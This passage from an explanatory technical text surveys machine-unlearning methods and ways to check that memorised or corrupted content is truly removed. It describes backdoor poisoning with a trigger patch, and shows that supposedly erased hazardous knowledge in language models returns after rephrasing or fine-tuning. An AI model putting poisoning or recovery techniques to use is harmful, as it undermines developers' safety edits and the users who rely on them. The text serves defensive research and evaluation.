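This arrangement gives a real network something like the private weights in the 100-example toy case, where setting one of them to zero removed the wrong label. The method needs no list of wrong labels, because every example gets private neurons.

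Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 image classifier this way on three datasets with 10% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after they switched off the private neurons.

| Dataset | Wrong labels in the training data | Correct labels in the training data | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
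| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to the best result one could expect. The network misclassifies 17.3% of new images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give any particular wrong label about 2% of the time by accident.

Using fewer neurons does not alone explain the benefit, because networks of similar size with ordinary dropout, or with most of their connections removed, still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels. Raising the proportion of shared neurons from 10% to 60%, with the larger of two settings for the private neurons, increased accuracy on correctly labelled training images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the network also kept more of the wrong labels (6.9% instead of 2.8%).

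### Which correct examples the network lost

Accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%. The training set has 45,000 such images, so the network lost about 4,100 correct labels, compared with about 4,800 wrong ones. The method therefore removed about six correct labels for every seven wrong ones.

Maini and colleagues found that most of the lost images were ambiguous, mislabelled in the original dataset, or unusual pictures that the network could classify correctly only by memorising them. The last group includes rare but valid examples, like the young cancer patient, which example-tied dropout cannot distinguish from mistakes.

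Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images still rose, probably because one label in ten was wrong and removing those errors helped more than losing the rare cases hurt. With fewer wrong labels, accuracy can fall. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, corrupted only 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. Networks trained with example-tied dropout then got 88.0% of new images right, compared with 89.9% for networks of the same size trained normally. Part of that loss may come from the method, because the network used after training differs slightly from the one that was trained.

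### Memorisation sinks for repeated text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, adapted the idea to text repeated many times in a language model's training data. They first checked whether removing the text after training would be enough. They trained a model with about 344 million weights on 20,000 simple short stories, plus 100 more repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they added strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text with Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, two of the localisation methods that Chang and colleagues had tested.

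Removing ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing the random strings, with both methods. Integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings but struggled to remove the stories at all. Many experiments on memorisation use random strings or random labels, so they may make removal look easier than it is for natural text.

Ghosal and colleagues offer an explanation for why training mixes a memorised story with general features even when a clean separation is possible. They analyse a simplified two-layer network in which training finds the solution with the smallest total squared weights. Suppose memorising a story requires a change of size 1. Putting the whole change in a new, separate direction adds 1² = 1 to the total. Splitting it into ten parts of 0.1, one in the new direction and nine in directions the network already uses, adds only about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so training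 splits it. The proof assumes that the existing weights are small, so that overlap with them adds little.

An obvious remedy is to let the repeated stories update only one group of neurons and all other text update only the rest. This is a form of gradient routing, which other researchers use to steer labelled topics into chosen weights. Here, the model learned general language more slowly, because most of its neurons could learn nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons also made the model worse at new text, and the damage grew as training went on.

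The second problem arises because the memorisation neurons stayed on for all text, so the rest of the model adapted to them, even though only the repeated stories had changed those neurons. Suppose a memorisation neuron lowers some output by 0.3 on every input. The other neurons then learn to raise that output by 0.3 to compensate. Switching off the memorisation neuron leaves the output 0.3 too high, even on text unrelated to the stories.

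Memorisation sinks avoid both problems by keeping most neurons shared and switching on the others only for some text. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were on for all text, and the remaining 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each sequence switched on 30% of the pool, or roughly 370 of 1,230 sinks per layer. The sequence's identity number determined which sinks were switched on, so every copy of a story used the same ones. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

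### Why the sinks need shielding

The shared neurons can still memorise a story in this design, but the method relies on memorised content fading when a model trains on something else. Toneva and colleagues had found this learning and forgetting in image classifiers, and Eichin and colleagues later found that training on other text tended to undo the learning of recited passages. General features mostly persist because other text keeps reinforcing them.

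A sink is off for most other text, so it forgets more slowly than a shared neuron. In simplified form, the bounds that Ghosal and colleagues derive say that the amount a group of neurons remembers about a repeated sequence is roughly

$$\gamma\,\big[\,k\,a - (N-k)\,q\,\epsilon\,c\,\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the size of the training steps, $k$ is the number of times the sequence appears, and $N$ is the total number of steps. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the size of each gain and loss, and $\epsilon$ measures how similar other sequences are to this one, as represented by these neurons. The important quantity is $q$, the share of other sequences for which the neurons are on. It is 1 for shared neurons and 0.3 for the sinks.

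Suppose that each appearance of a story adds 1 unit of memory, and each of the other sequences removes 0.02 units from the neurons it uses. If the story appears once every 40 steps, the shared neurons lose 39 × 0.02 = 0.78 between appearances and keep 0.22. The sinks are each used by only 30% of the other sequences, so they lose 39 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.23 and keep 0.77. When the story next appears, the sinks already predict much of it, so the error is small and the shared neurons get only a small update.

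Ghosal and colleagues observed something like this when they repeated one sequence every 40 training steps. Late in training, the loss on that sequence kept rising and falling sharply in an ordinary model but fluctuated much less in a model with sinks. If the explanation is right, sinks should also stop working when they are on too often, and performance did break down when each sequence switched on 70% of the pool.

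### Results in language models

On the repeated stories, the ordinary model's loss was close to zero, so it had memorised them almost perfectly. With the sinks switched off, the loss rose to about two-thirds of the level in a model that had not memorised them. Loss on new stories was about the same as in the ordinary model and lower than in a model trained without the repeated stories, so the model had kept the general benefit of the repeated text.

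Ghosal and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from a general web collection, mixed with repeated copies of 5,000 short stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. With the sinks off, the models did no worse on new stories than models that had trained on each story only once.

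Closing half the gap still leaves a good deal of memorisation, possibly because the sinks are only in the feed-forward layers. Eichin and colleagues linked recitation mostly to weights in the attention layers, which have no sinks. The experiments also measured loss, not how often the models recite memorised text, and nobody has tested these models against determined attempts to extract that text.

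In the small-scale experiments, sinks isolated memorised stories at every model size tested, but the smaller the model, the more its loss on new text rose compared with an ordinary model of the same size, probably because small models have less spare capacity. The trend is encouraging for larger models, although 1.7 billion weights is still small for a language model.

The biggest practical difficulty is that every copy of a text must have the same identity. When Ghosal and colleagues gave some appearances of each repeated story a random identity, the method tolerated errors in up to 10% of appearances, but at 50% it no longer isolated memorisation well. In the larger experiments, the identity was a hash, a number computed from all the tokens in a document. Two copies of a software licence with different names at the top would normally get different hashes, and so different sinks. Web text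 contains many such near-copies, so a real training run would need a way to group them first.

### Poisoned images are easy to learn

Both methods assume that unwanted content belongs to individual examples or sequences. An attacker can break this assumption by poisoning the training data with a trigger. For instance, the attacker might put a small white patch in the corner of 1,000 photographs of all kinds and label them all "aeroplane". A network trained on them behaves normally except that it classifies images with the patch as aeroplanes.

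Each of the 1,000 poisoned images has a wrong label, but the patch predicts that label in all of them, so the network learns the trigger as a general feature without having to memorise the images one by one. Simplicity bias also favours the trigger, since a white patch is much simpler than the shape of an aeroplane.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In every case, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than on clean ones during the first few epochs, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. The loss fell somewhat more slowly for two attacks that hide the trigger in the network's internal features, but the poisoned images were still easier to learn than the clean ones.

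Methods that look for hard examples therefore miss poisoned images, which have memorisation scores near 0, like a wolf in a dataset where every wolf is labelled as a husky. If the data were sorted from hardest to easiest, rare but correct photographs would be near the top and the poison near the bottom. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* instead treats an unusually low loss early in training as a sign of poison, though ordinary easy images can also have a low loss.

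Example-tied dropout fails for the same reason. The shared neurons are on for every poisoned image, so they learn the trigger, and switching off the private neurons does not remove it. Schoepf and colleagues confirmed this by testing networks of several sizes. Smaller networks and example-tied dropout both reduced memorisation of random wrong labels, but neither had much effect on the trigger. They point out that a trigger is much like any other concept a network learns, such as a stop sign.

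### Regularity and discovery rate

Schoepf and colleagues use two properties of corrupted data, regularity and discovery rate, to explain when different removal methods work. Regularity is how much the corrupted examples share a pattern. The researchers suggest measuring it with the C-score, which is highest for examples that are easy to predict from the others. The discovery rate is the fraction of corrupted examples identified when removal begins.

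The discovery rate comes from *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Goel and colleagues, who argue that developers can expect to find only a fraction of the manipulated data in a very large training set. The retrained model is then the wrong target, because the undiscovered examples are still in the retain set. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the right target is a model that never trained on any corrupted example, found or not. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, existing methods get worse rapidly once the discovery rate falls below 80%.

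Schoepf and colleagues compared methods on three kinds of corruption, with discovery rates from 10% to 100%:

- Random wrong labels have low regularity. Each image gets an incorrect label with no pattern.
- Swapped classes have medium regularity. A number of images from each of two classes carry the other class's label, as if an annotator had confused cats with dogs.
- A poison trigger has high regularity. All the images share the same mark and the same wrong label.

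The effect of removing only some corrupted examples depends on whether they share a pattern. Suppose a developer finds half of 1,000 corrupted images and retrains without them. If the labels are wrong at random, the network memorises the other 500 errors again, but it classifies the 500 removed images about as accurately as new ones. If the images share a trigger patch, the network learns the trigger again from the remaining 500 and misclassifies every image with the patch. Even a few undiscovered poisoned images can be enough for it to relearn the trigger.

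| Method | How it works | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, SCRUB | Train on the retain set, with or without pushing the network away from its old answers on the forget set | All the corrupted examples are known | Some are unknown, above all with a trigger |
| Potion | Weakens weights that matter unusually much for the forget set, until accuracy on it drops | Trigger, even if most poisoned images are unknown | Random wrong labels and swapped classes |
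| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set and ignores the retain set | Trigger | Random wrong labels |
| Example-tied dropout | Uses private neurons during training | Random wrong labels and swapped classes, with no list | Trigger |

Potion has the opposite weakness to example-tied dropout. A trigger may depend on a small group of weights, so weakening those weights removes it. But random wrong labels have nothing in common, and the network probably stores them in many places. Potion keeps weakening weights until accuracy on the forget set falls, and by then it has often ruined the network. Across all the tests on a ResNet-9, the network's accuracy on new images after Potion averaged only 53%.

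A developer who knows what kind of corruption the data contains could choose a suitable method from the table. But a developer may have only a few hundred suspicious images and not know whether they share a pattern.

### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Schoepf and colleagues designed Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) to handle all three kinds of corruption. It keeps the idea of separate neurons but adds them after training, and it gives all the known corrupted examples the same ones. It has four steps:

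1. Expand. Add new neurons with random starting weights to the trained network.
2. Remove. Raise the loss on the forget set, using only the original part of the network, until accuracy on the corrupted labels falls below 20%. This step does not use the retain set, so it cannot bring the corruption back, but it damages the network's general ability.
3. Repair and redirect. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the corrupted examples. Every example uses the whole original part and 20% of the new neurons. The known corrupted examples all use the same 20%, while each of the others has its own random selection. At the same time, keep raising the forget-set loss in the original part.
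4. Drop. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a few epochs, discard the new neurons.

The third step is the unusual one, because it trains the network on the corrupted labels again. Training on the whole dataset repairs general ability, but some undiscovered poison will be in that data, and the network will learn it somewhere. Step 3 therefore makes it easier to learn in the new neurons than in the original ones. With the settings used in the experiments, the quantity to minimise is

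$$2\log\left(1+\frac{L_{\text{enlarged}}(\text{all data})}{L^{0}_{\text{enlarged}}(\text{all data})}\right) - 2\log\left(1+\frac{L_{\text{original}}(\text{forget set})}{L^{0}_{\text{original}}(\text{forget set})}\right)$$

where $L$ is the current loss and $L^{0}$ is the loss before removal began. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite signs, which produces the described effect only if training maximises it.) The first term lowers the enlarged network's loss on everything, and the second raises the original part's loss on the known corrupted examples.

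The logarithm weakens the second term's push to raise the forget-set loss as that loss grows, which plain gradient ascent does not do. If $r$ is the ratio of the current forget-set loss to its starting value, the push is proportional to 1/(1 + r), which falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/10 when the loss reaches nine times its starting value. The term is adapted from negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making language models forget.

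In example-tied dropout, the poisoned images have different private neurons, so only the shared neurons are on for all of them. REM can capture a trigger because it also gives the known poisoned images a common set of new neurons, which can learn the trigger as a group. An undiscovered poisoned image gets a random selection of new neurons, but on average a fifth of them belong to that set, which may help steer its influence there too.

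Schoepf and colleagues argue that if the separate neurons are present from the start of training, there is a real risk that they will also learn general knowledge, which would be lost when they are discarded. If they are added after training, the original neurons already contain general features, so it is easier for the network to reuse those features than to learn them again in the new neurons.

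### How well redirection works

Schoepf and colleagues confirmed that the corruption moved into the new neurons in a test that used the trigger, with half of the poisoned images known. At first, the original part of the network gave 99% of the poisoned images the attacker's label. Over five epochs this fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes, while the enlarged network still gave many of them that label.

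The next table averages the results over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates. Each test used 1,000 corrupted training images. The combined score is the product of the first two columns, much as the tug-of-war score is the product of its three terms. The last column gives the combined score for a vision transformer trained on house numbers.

| Method | Corrupted images given their true label | Accuracy on new images | Combined score, CIFAR-10 | Combined score, house numbers |
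|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 | 51.0 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 | ran out of memory |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 42.7 | 55.3 |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Example-tied dropout | 57.0% | 88.0% | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 | 73.3 |

REM ranks first on both datasets and is the only method that does not perform very poorly on any kind of corruption. Gradient ascent and NPO have good average scores but do poorly on random wrong labels. Retraining scores worse than either because the retain set still contains the undiscovered corrupted examples.

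REM's lead depends on the network, however. These CIFAR-10 results are for a network at half its normal capacity, which memorises fewer wrong labels. At full capacity, REM gave only 65% of the corrupted images their true label and its combined score fell to 59.7, though the next best method scored 47.2. On a third dataset with only 100 corrupted images, REM scored 61.0 and SCRUB 54.5. Fewer corrupted images remain undiscovered there, so training on the retain set does less harm.

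Most of the full method's gain over NPO comes from repairing the network while continuing to suppress the known corrupted examples, rather than from redirection. Schoepf and colleagues tested a version without redirection, which fine-tuned on the retain set while keeping the forget-set loss high. It scored 69.8, compared with 73.4 for the full method and 56.4 for NPO alone. Redirection therefore adds 3.6 points, and the two scores being compared have standard errors of 1.9 and 1.4 points. It may add more than this average in some cases, such as a trigger with few known examples.

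REM took 10.7% as long as the original training, compared with 14.0% for SCRUB and 0.2% for both gradient ascent and NPO. It also needs the full training data and enough memory for the enlarged network. Combining REM with example-tied dropout restored more true labels (83.3%) but lowered accuracy on new images to 88.1%, so the combined score hardly changed.

Schoepf and colleagues consider REM's random selection of new neurons its main weakness. An idealised version, which gave every corrupted example the same new neurons, did somewhat better, but it required all the corrupted examples to be identified. They suggest that flexible selection might group undiscovered corrupted examples with the known ones.

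Another limitation is that each test contained only one kind of corruption. If the forget set consisted of wrong labels and the data also contained a trigger nobody had noticed, REM would have no example of the trigger to redirect. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open the question of when to spend more effort on finding bad examples and when to rely on a method to generalise from a few. All the tests of REM also used image classifiers.

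### Imitating the corruption when the data is gone

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, start from a harder position, in which the developer no longer has the training data but knows what type of corruption it contained. Their method, called CUTS, imitates the corruption on new images and briefly fine-tunes the network on them, which makes the problem worse. The change in the weights gives a direction, and CUTS moves the original weights the opposite way:

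$$\theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}} - \theta)$$

For a trigger, the method sets $\alpha$ to the smallest value at which at most 1% of the imitation poisoned images get the attacker's label, which requires knowing what the trigger looks like. For wrong labels, it chooses the value at which images with similar internal representations most often get the same prediction.

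In tests with triggers, Mozafari and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the network's accuracy on new images by the share of attacks that failed. CUTS scored 90.3 on average, close to the 94.5 of a network that had never trained on the poisoned images. Potion scored 54.5 because it wrecked the network when many of the images were poisoned.

CUTS also helped with random wrong labels, which is harder to explain because the imitation labels have nothing in common with the ones the network memorised. A pre-trained image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels improved from 76.2% to 95.5% accuracy on new images, compared with 98.5% for a model trained only on the correctly labelled images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, compared with 87.4% when trained only on the correctly labelled images. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that pre-training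 leaves the correct and corrupted content in more separate directions, so subtracting the corrupted content does less harm to the correct content.

If correct labels are available, fine-tuning on them may be simpler than using CUTS. On a large set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, but fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images raised it to 71.6%. Subtracting the corruption also changed the model's predictions on some uncorrupted training images. As $\alpha$ increased, the first predictions to change were often on atypical or ambiguous images, much like those that example-tied dropout lost.

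## How to check that the content is gone

Most results so far rest on how often the edited model still gives the unwanted answers and how well it does on everything else. Both measures can look good when the content is still in the weights, or when nearly all the damage is to a few wanted examples. It makes sense to test the model's ordinary answers first and try to recover the content last, because a method that fails an early check doesn't need the later ones.

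### Compare with the retrained model

The target is the accuracy on the forget set of a model retrained without it, which is rarely zero. Suppose a hospital removes 200 patients' scans from a diagnostic network. A network retrained without those scans diagnoses 164 of the patients correctly (82%), the same rate as for new patients. Method A, which leaves a network that gets 168 right, is closer to this target than method B, which leaves one that gets 20 right.

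A is much closer to the target, although the hospital will choose B if it looks for the lowest score. B's network is wrong about 90% of the removed patients and, at best, 18% of other new patients. Because a wrong answer is five times as likely for someone who asked to be removed, anyone who has a patient's scan can get a good clue to whether that patient asked by running it through the network. The removed patients would also get bad diagnoses if they came back.

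This problem occurs with real methods. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) removed 2,000 photographs, half of one class, from a CIFAR-10 classifier. A network retrained without them got 9.5% of them wrong, while gradient ascent produced a network that got 61% wrong. A simple membership inference attack did little to reveal the problem, because it classed all the photographs as training data after gradient ascent.

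Retrained models also differ from each other, so comparing against only one is not enough. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) removed half of the couches from CIFAR-100 and retrained five networks, which averaged 47.4% on the removed couches, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. A method that scores 3 points from that average may be as close to it as another retrained network would be.

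If retraining takes too much compute, accuracy on new examples of the same kind can give a rough target for accuracy on the removed ones. The retrained networks classified 49.6% of new couch images correctly, close to their score on the removed ones. This only works if the forget set is typical, because a retrained model does far worse on heavily memorised images than on new ones.

### Check text for near matches and altered prompts

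For text, checking only for exact matches misses near-copies. Edit distance detects them by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

Suppose the original is "The committee shall meet on the first Monday of each month", and the model writes "will" instead of "shall". An exact-match test would count the sentence as forgotten, but the edit distance is only one word in 11, so the texts are 91% the same. Comparing them position by position can also mislead. If the model left out the first "The", every later word would be one place too early and the score would be zero, although the edit distance would still be one word. None of these measures detects a paraphrase that reveals a private fact from the original, so a tester also has to ask the model about the fact.

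The next step is to change the prompt. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that recitation depends on abstract internal states that many different prompts can produce. Blocking one prompt may therefore leave others that work. They tested this on GPT-Neo 125M, using passages with a 50-token opening and a memorised 50-token continuation. For each passage they made about 1,000 altered prompts of two kinds:

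- Shifted prompts start later in the opening or run up to 20 tokens into the continuation.
- Reworded prompts replace a word, or a run of digits or characters, with something similar.

The table gives the average number of tokens the model reproduced exactly, taking the best result over all the prompts of each kind.

| Removal method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
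| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Adjusting a small share of the weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Switching off selected neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. Switching off neurons was more robust, but the model often responded to the altered prompts with repetitive text.

The best of a thousand attempts will naturally beat a single one, and some of the shifted prompts reveal part of the answer. A fair comparison would run the same prompts on a model that was never trained on the passages. In a separate experiment by Huang and colleagues, such a model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens. But lucky guesses can't plausibly explain full recitation of more than half the passages.

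Merullo and colleagues used these tests on their curvature edit and on BalancedSubnet and found the two about equally robust. The removal of factual knowledge needs the same kind of testing. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods for removing hazardous knowledge from language models and found that rephrasing a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold.

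### Look for damage near the forget set

Average accuracy on the retain set can hide a large drop in accuracy on the retained examples most like the removed ones, as the couch experiment shows. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Removed couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
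| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Relabelling | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 58.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would change without the forget set, loses only 0.3 points on the retained images as a whole (first column) but 25 points on the retained couches. Couches make up about 0.5% of the retained images, so their loss lowers the overall figure by only about 0.13 points.

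After gradient ascent, the network did slightly worse on the couches it was supposed to keep than on those it was supposed to forget. The retrained network did more than 50 points better on the couches to be kept. So gradient ascent had mostly made the network worse at recognising couches in general, without removing much that was specific to the deleted ones.

Dolgova and Stich explain the pattern with linear regression. After gradient ascent on one removed example $x_f$, the extra squared error on a retained example $x_q$, compared with retraining, is approximately

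$$\text{extra error} \approx c\,\sigma^2 \langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data, $c$ depends on the removed example and on how long the ascent runs, and $\langle x_q, x_f \rangle$ measures how far the two examples' features point the same way. If all the features have length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 suffers nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

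In one analysis of a simple classifier, fine-tuning on the retain set while relabelling the forget set can restore the right predictions for the retained examples, but the classifier may still get new examples wrong if they resemble the removed ones. The check should therefore include new examples as well as retained ones.

Their remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on only the retained images closest to the forget set and uses its predictions as labels for the removed images. This came closest to retraining overall and took about 15% of the time, though it still lost 6.6 points on new couches. Using nearby images was essential. A small network trained on randomly chosen retained images recognised almost none of the removed couches, and using its predictions lowered the main network's accuracy on them to 20%, well below the target.

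You can run this check by grouping the retained and new examples by how similar their internal representations are to those of the forget set, then measuring accuracy for each group. Chang and colleagues did a comparable test on text and found that removing one mailing address from a language model also damaged its memory of other addresses.

### Add a little noise to the forgotten inputs

A network can match the retrained model on a removed photograph but behave differently on a slightly altered copy. Hsu and colleagues call one form of this residual knowledge. For a removed image $x$ with label $y$, they measure it with the ratio

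$$r(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned model labels } x' \text{ as } y]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model labels } x' \text{ as } y]}$$

where $x'$ is the image with a little random noise added. If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still knows something about the image.

They first tested noisy gradient descent, which fine-tunes the network on the retain set and adds random noise to each update. With image noise too faint to notice, 8.5% of the 2,000 removed CIFAR-10 photographs had a ratio above 1. A second method, based on a linear approximation of the network, did worse on a small dataset with 100 removed images, where the share was 11% at the same level of image noise and 48% at the highest level tested.

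These numbers are hard to interpret without a second retrained model. Two retrained models would also respond differently to some noisy images, giving one of them a ratio above 1 even though neither had trained on those images. The count may also miss some traces. It is zero when there is no noise, even though the linear method's network recognised at least 6% of the removed images that the retrained one did not. The count probably leaves out images that the retrained model never gets right, because their ratio would require dividing by zero.

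The main problem with noisy gradient descent was fragility, not residual knowledge. At the highest noise level, its network got 91% of the altered images wrong, compared with 27% for the retrained model. Remembering the images would have led to fewer errors, so residual knowledge can't account for most of the difference.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that disagreement on slightly altered inputs is hard to avoid when images have many pixels, even if the two models are statistically similar. Their proof assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which may not hold for realistic images. The noise test is worth running because it needs no further training once a retrained model exists, but its baseline should be the difference between two retrained models.

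### Try to bring the content back

Relearning tests train the edited model further and check whether the removed content returns unusually fast. They can reveal traces of the content that don't show in the model's answers. In the experiment with 2,000 removed photographs, NegGrad+ came close to the retrained model on average accuracy and membership inference. But after one epoch of training on the forget set, its loss on that set returned to roughly the original level, while the retrained model needed about 17 epochs.

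Relearning speed is hard to judge without a retrained model for comparison. On the small dataset, even the retrained model needed only about three epochs to learn the examples. The test also trains the model on those examples, so some of what the model knows afterwards is newly learned.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) solved the second problem by splitting the removed facts into two sets. The tester fine-tunes the model on one set and asks it about the other. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help the model guess the rest. If the model then recalls facts it wasn't fine-tuned on, they must still have been in the weights.

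They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with three removal methods. One worked like NegGrad+, one scrambled the model's internal activity on the forget set, and one trained the model on wrong answers. Each test used 628 facts for training and 157 for checking, and the result was a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the edited model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

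For facts the model had learned during its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. For invented birthdays added by fine-tuning, it was below 35% with two of the three methods, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. The questions were multiple choice, and if there are four options and the original model scores 90%, guessing gives a recovery rate of 28%.

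Content that a researcher adds by fine-tuning can be easier to remove than content from the original training, so a test that uses only planted sentences may overstate how well a method removes the original content. These results are from 2024 and provide little evidence about newer methods.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They stored birthdays in a model by training only the first half of its layers, then hid them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. A model that passes the test may still contain the knowledge, because if each fact is hidden in a separate place, fine-tuning on some facts may not recover the rest.

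*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced layered unlearning, which makes use of this weakness. The method divides the facts into groups A, B and C. It first trains the model to forget A while keeping B and C, then to forget A and B while keeping C, and finally to forget all three. Each stage is meant to create a separate block, so that removing the last block does not remove the first.

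They tested layered removal on a 7-billion-weight model, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on C raised accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary removal, but only to 26%, about the level of guessing, after layered removal. The protection worked in only one direction. Fine-tuning on A raised accuracy on C to 50% after layered removal, compared with 45% after ordinary removal.

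Fine-tuning on ordinary text about C instead of quiz questions raised accuracy on A to 36%, even after layered removal. So some of the knowledge was still there, and the removal had looked successful partly because of the test's format. A relearning test should therefore use more than one format and more than one way of dividing the facts. This soon takes a lot of compute, since three groups give six possible combinations to train on and ten groups give 1,022. Training on unrelated data is also worth trying, because Doshi and Stickland found that it could almost completely restore the supposedly removed knowledge.

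### Distil the edited model into a fresh network

If the content comes back, one remedy is distillation, which trains a second network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of the first (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested why this might make removal more durable. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and an ideal model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's outputs on both languages until their outputs hardly differed.

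After fine-tuning on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the ideal model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. The bilingual model and the third model behaved almost identically before fine-tuning, so comparing their outputs on that text would not have shown which one still had Korean in its weights.

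In practice the ideal model doesn't exist, so Lee and colleagues used a model edited with an ordinary removal method as the teacher. The student learned to do what the teacher did but did not inherit the hidden ability in the teacher's weights. To save computing time, the student can also start from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

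Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the teacher's weights to erase. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but requires more distillation to repair the student.

At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That saving is modest, and the larger benefit is that the method requires labels for only 0.01% of the training data instead of all of it. For a small image classifier with a known forget set, ordinary retraining is probably still better.

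Results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model. Distillation made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled the model too briefly, using 0.015% as much text as its original training.

Distillation can't repair a poor edit, because the student can learn any unwanted answer that the teacher still gives. It may also lose wanted rare facts, as the curvature edit did, because a fact that seldom affects the teacher's predictions on the distillation text probably won't reach the student.

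### Which methods have passed which checks

Researchers have applied the early checks to removal methods based on memorised examples much more often than the later ones.

| Check | Methods tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with retraining | DEL, RUM | Close on average |
| Altered prompts | Weight and neuron selection for memorised text, BalancedSubnet, curvature edit | Some of the text returns |
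| Damage to similar examples | Neuron selection for memorised text | Related passages suffer too |
| Noise added to forgotten inputs | NegGrad+ and SCRUB, without grouping by memorisation | Some residual knowledge, depending on the type of noise |
| Relearning | NegGrad+ and SCRUB, without grouping by memorisation | NegGrad+ relearned in one epoch, SCRUB took more than 30 |

The most important gap in the evidence is how easily a model could relearn the removed content. The main results for DEL, RUM, REM and BalancedSubnet cover only accuracy, membership inference or recitation. Distilling a model after one of these edits also remains to be tested.

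Memorised examples are well suited to Deeb and Roger's test. Random wrong labels are independent of each other, so a tester could remove 1,000 of them, fine-tune the network on 800, and check whether it gives the other 200 examples their old wrong labels. Unrelated memorised passages would also work. The tester could give a retrained model the same fine-tuning to measure how often the old labels or passages appear by chance.

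### A short checklist

1. Retrain at least two models without the forget set, using different random starting weights. Count a forget-set accuracy well below theirs as a failure, just like one well above.
2. For text, report edit distance as well as exact match. Shift and reword the prompts, and try the same prompts on a model that never trained on the text.
3. Measure accuracy on the retained and new examples most similar to the forget set.
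4. Add faint noise to the forgotten inputs, and compare any difference from retraining with the difference between the two retrained models.
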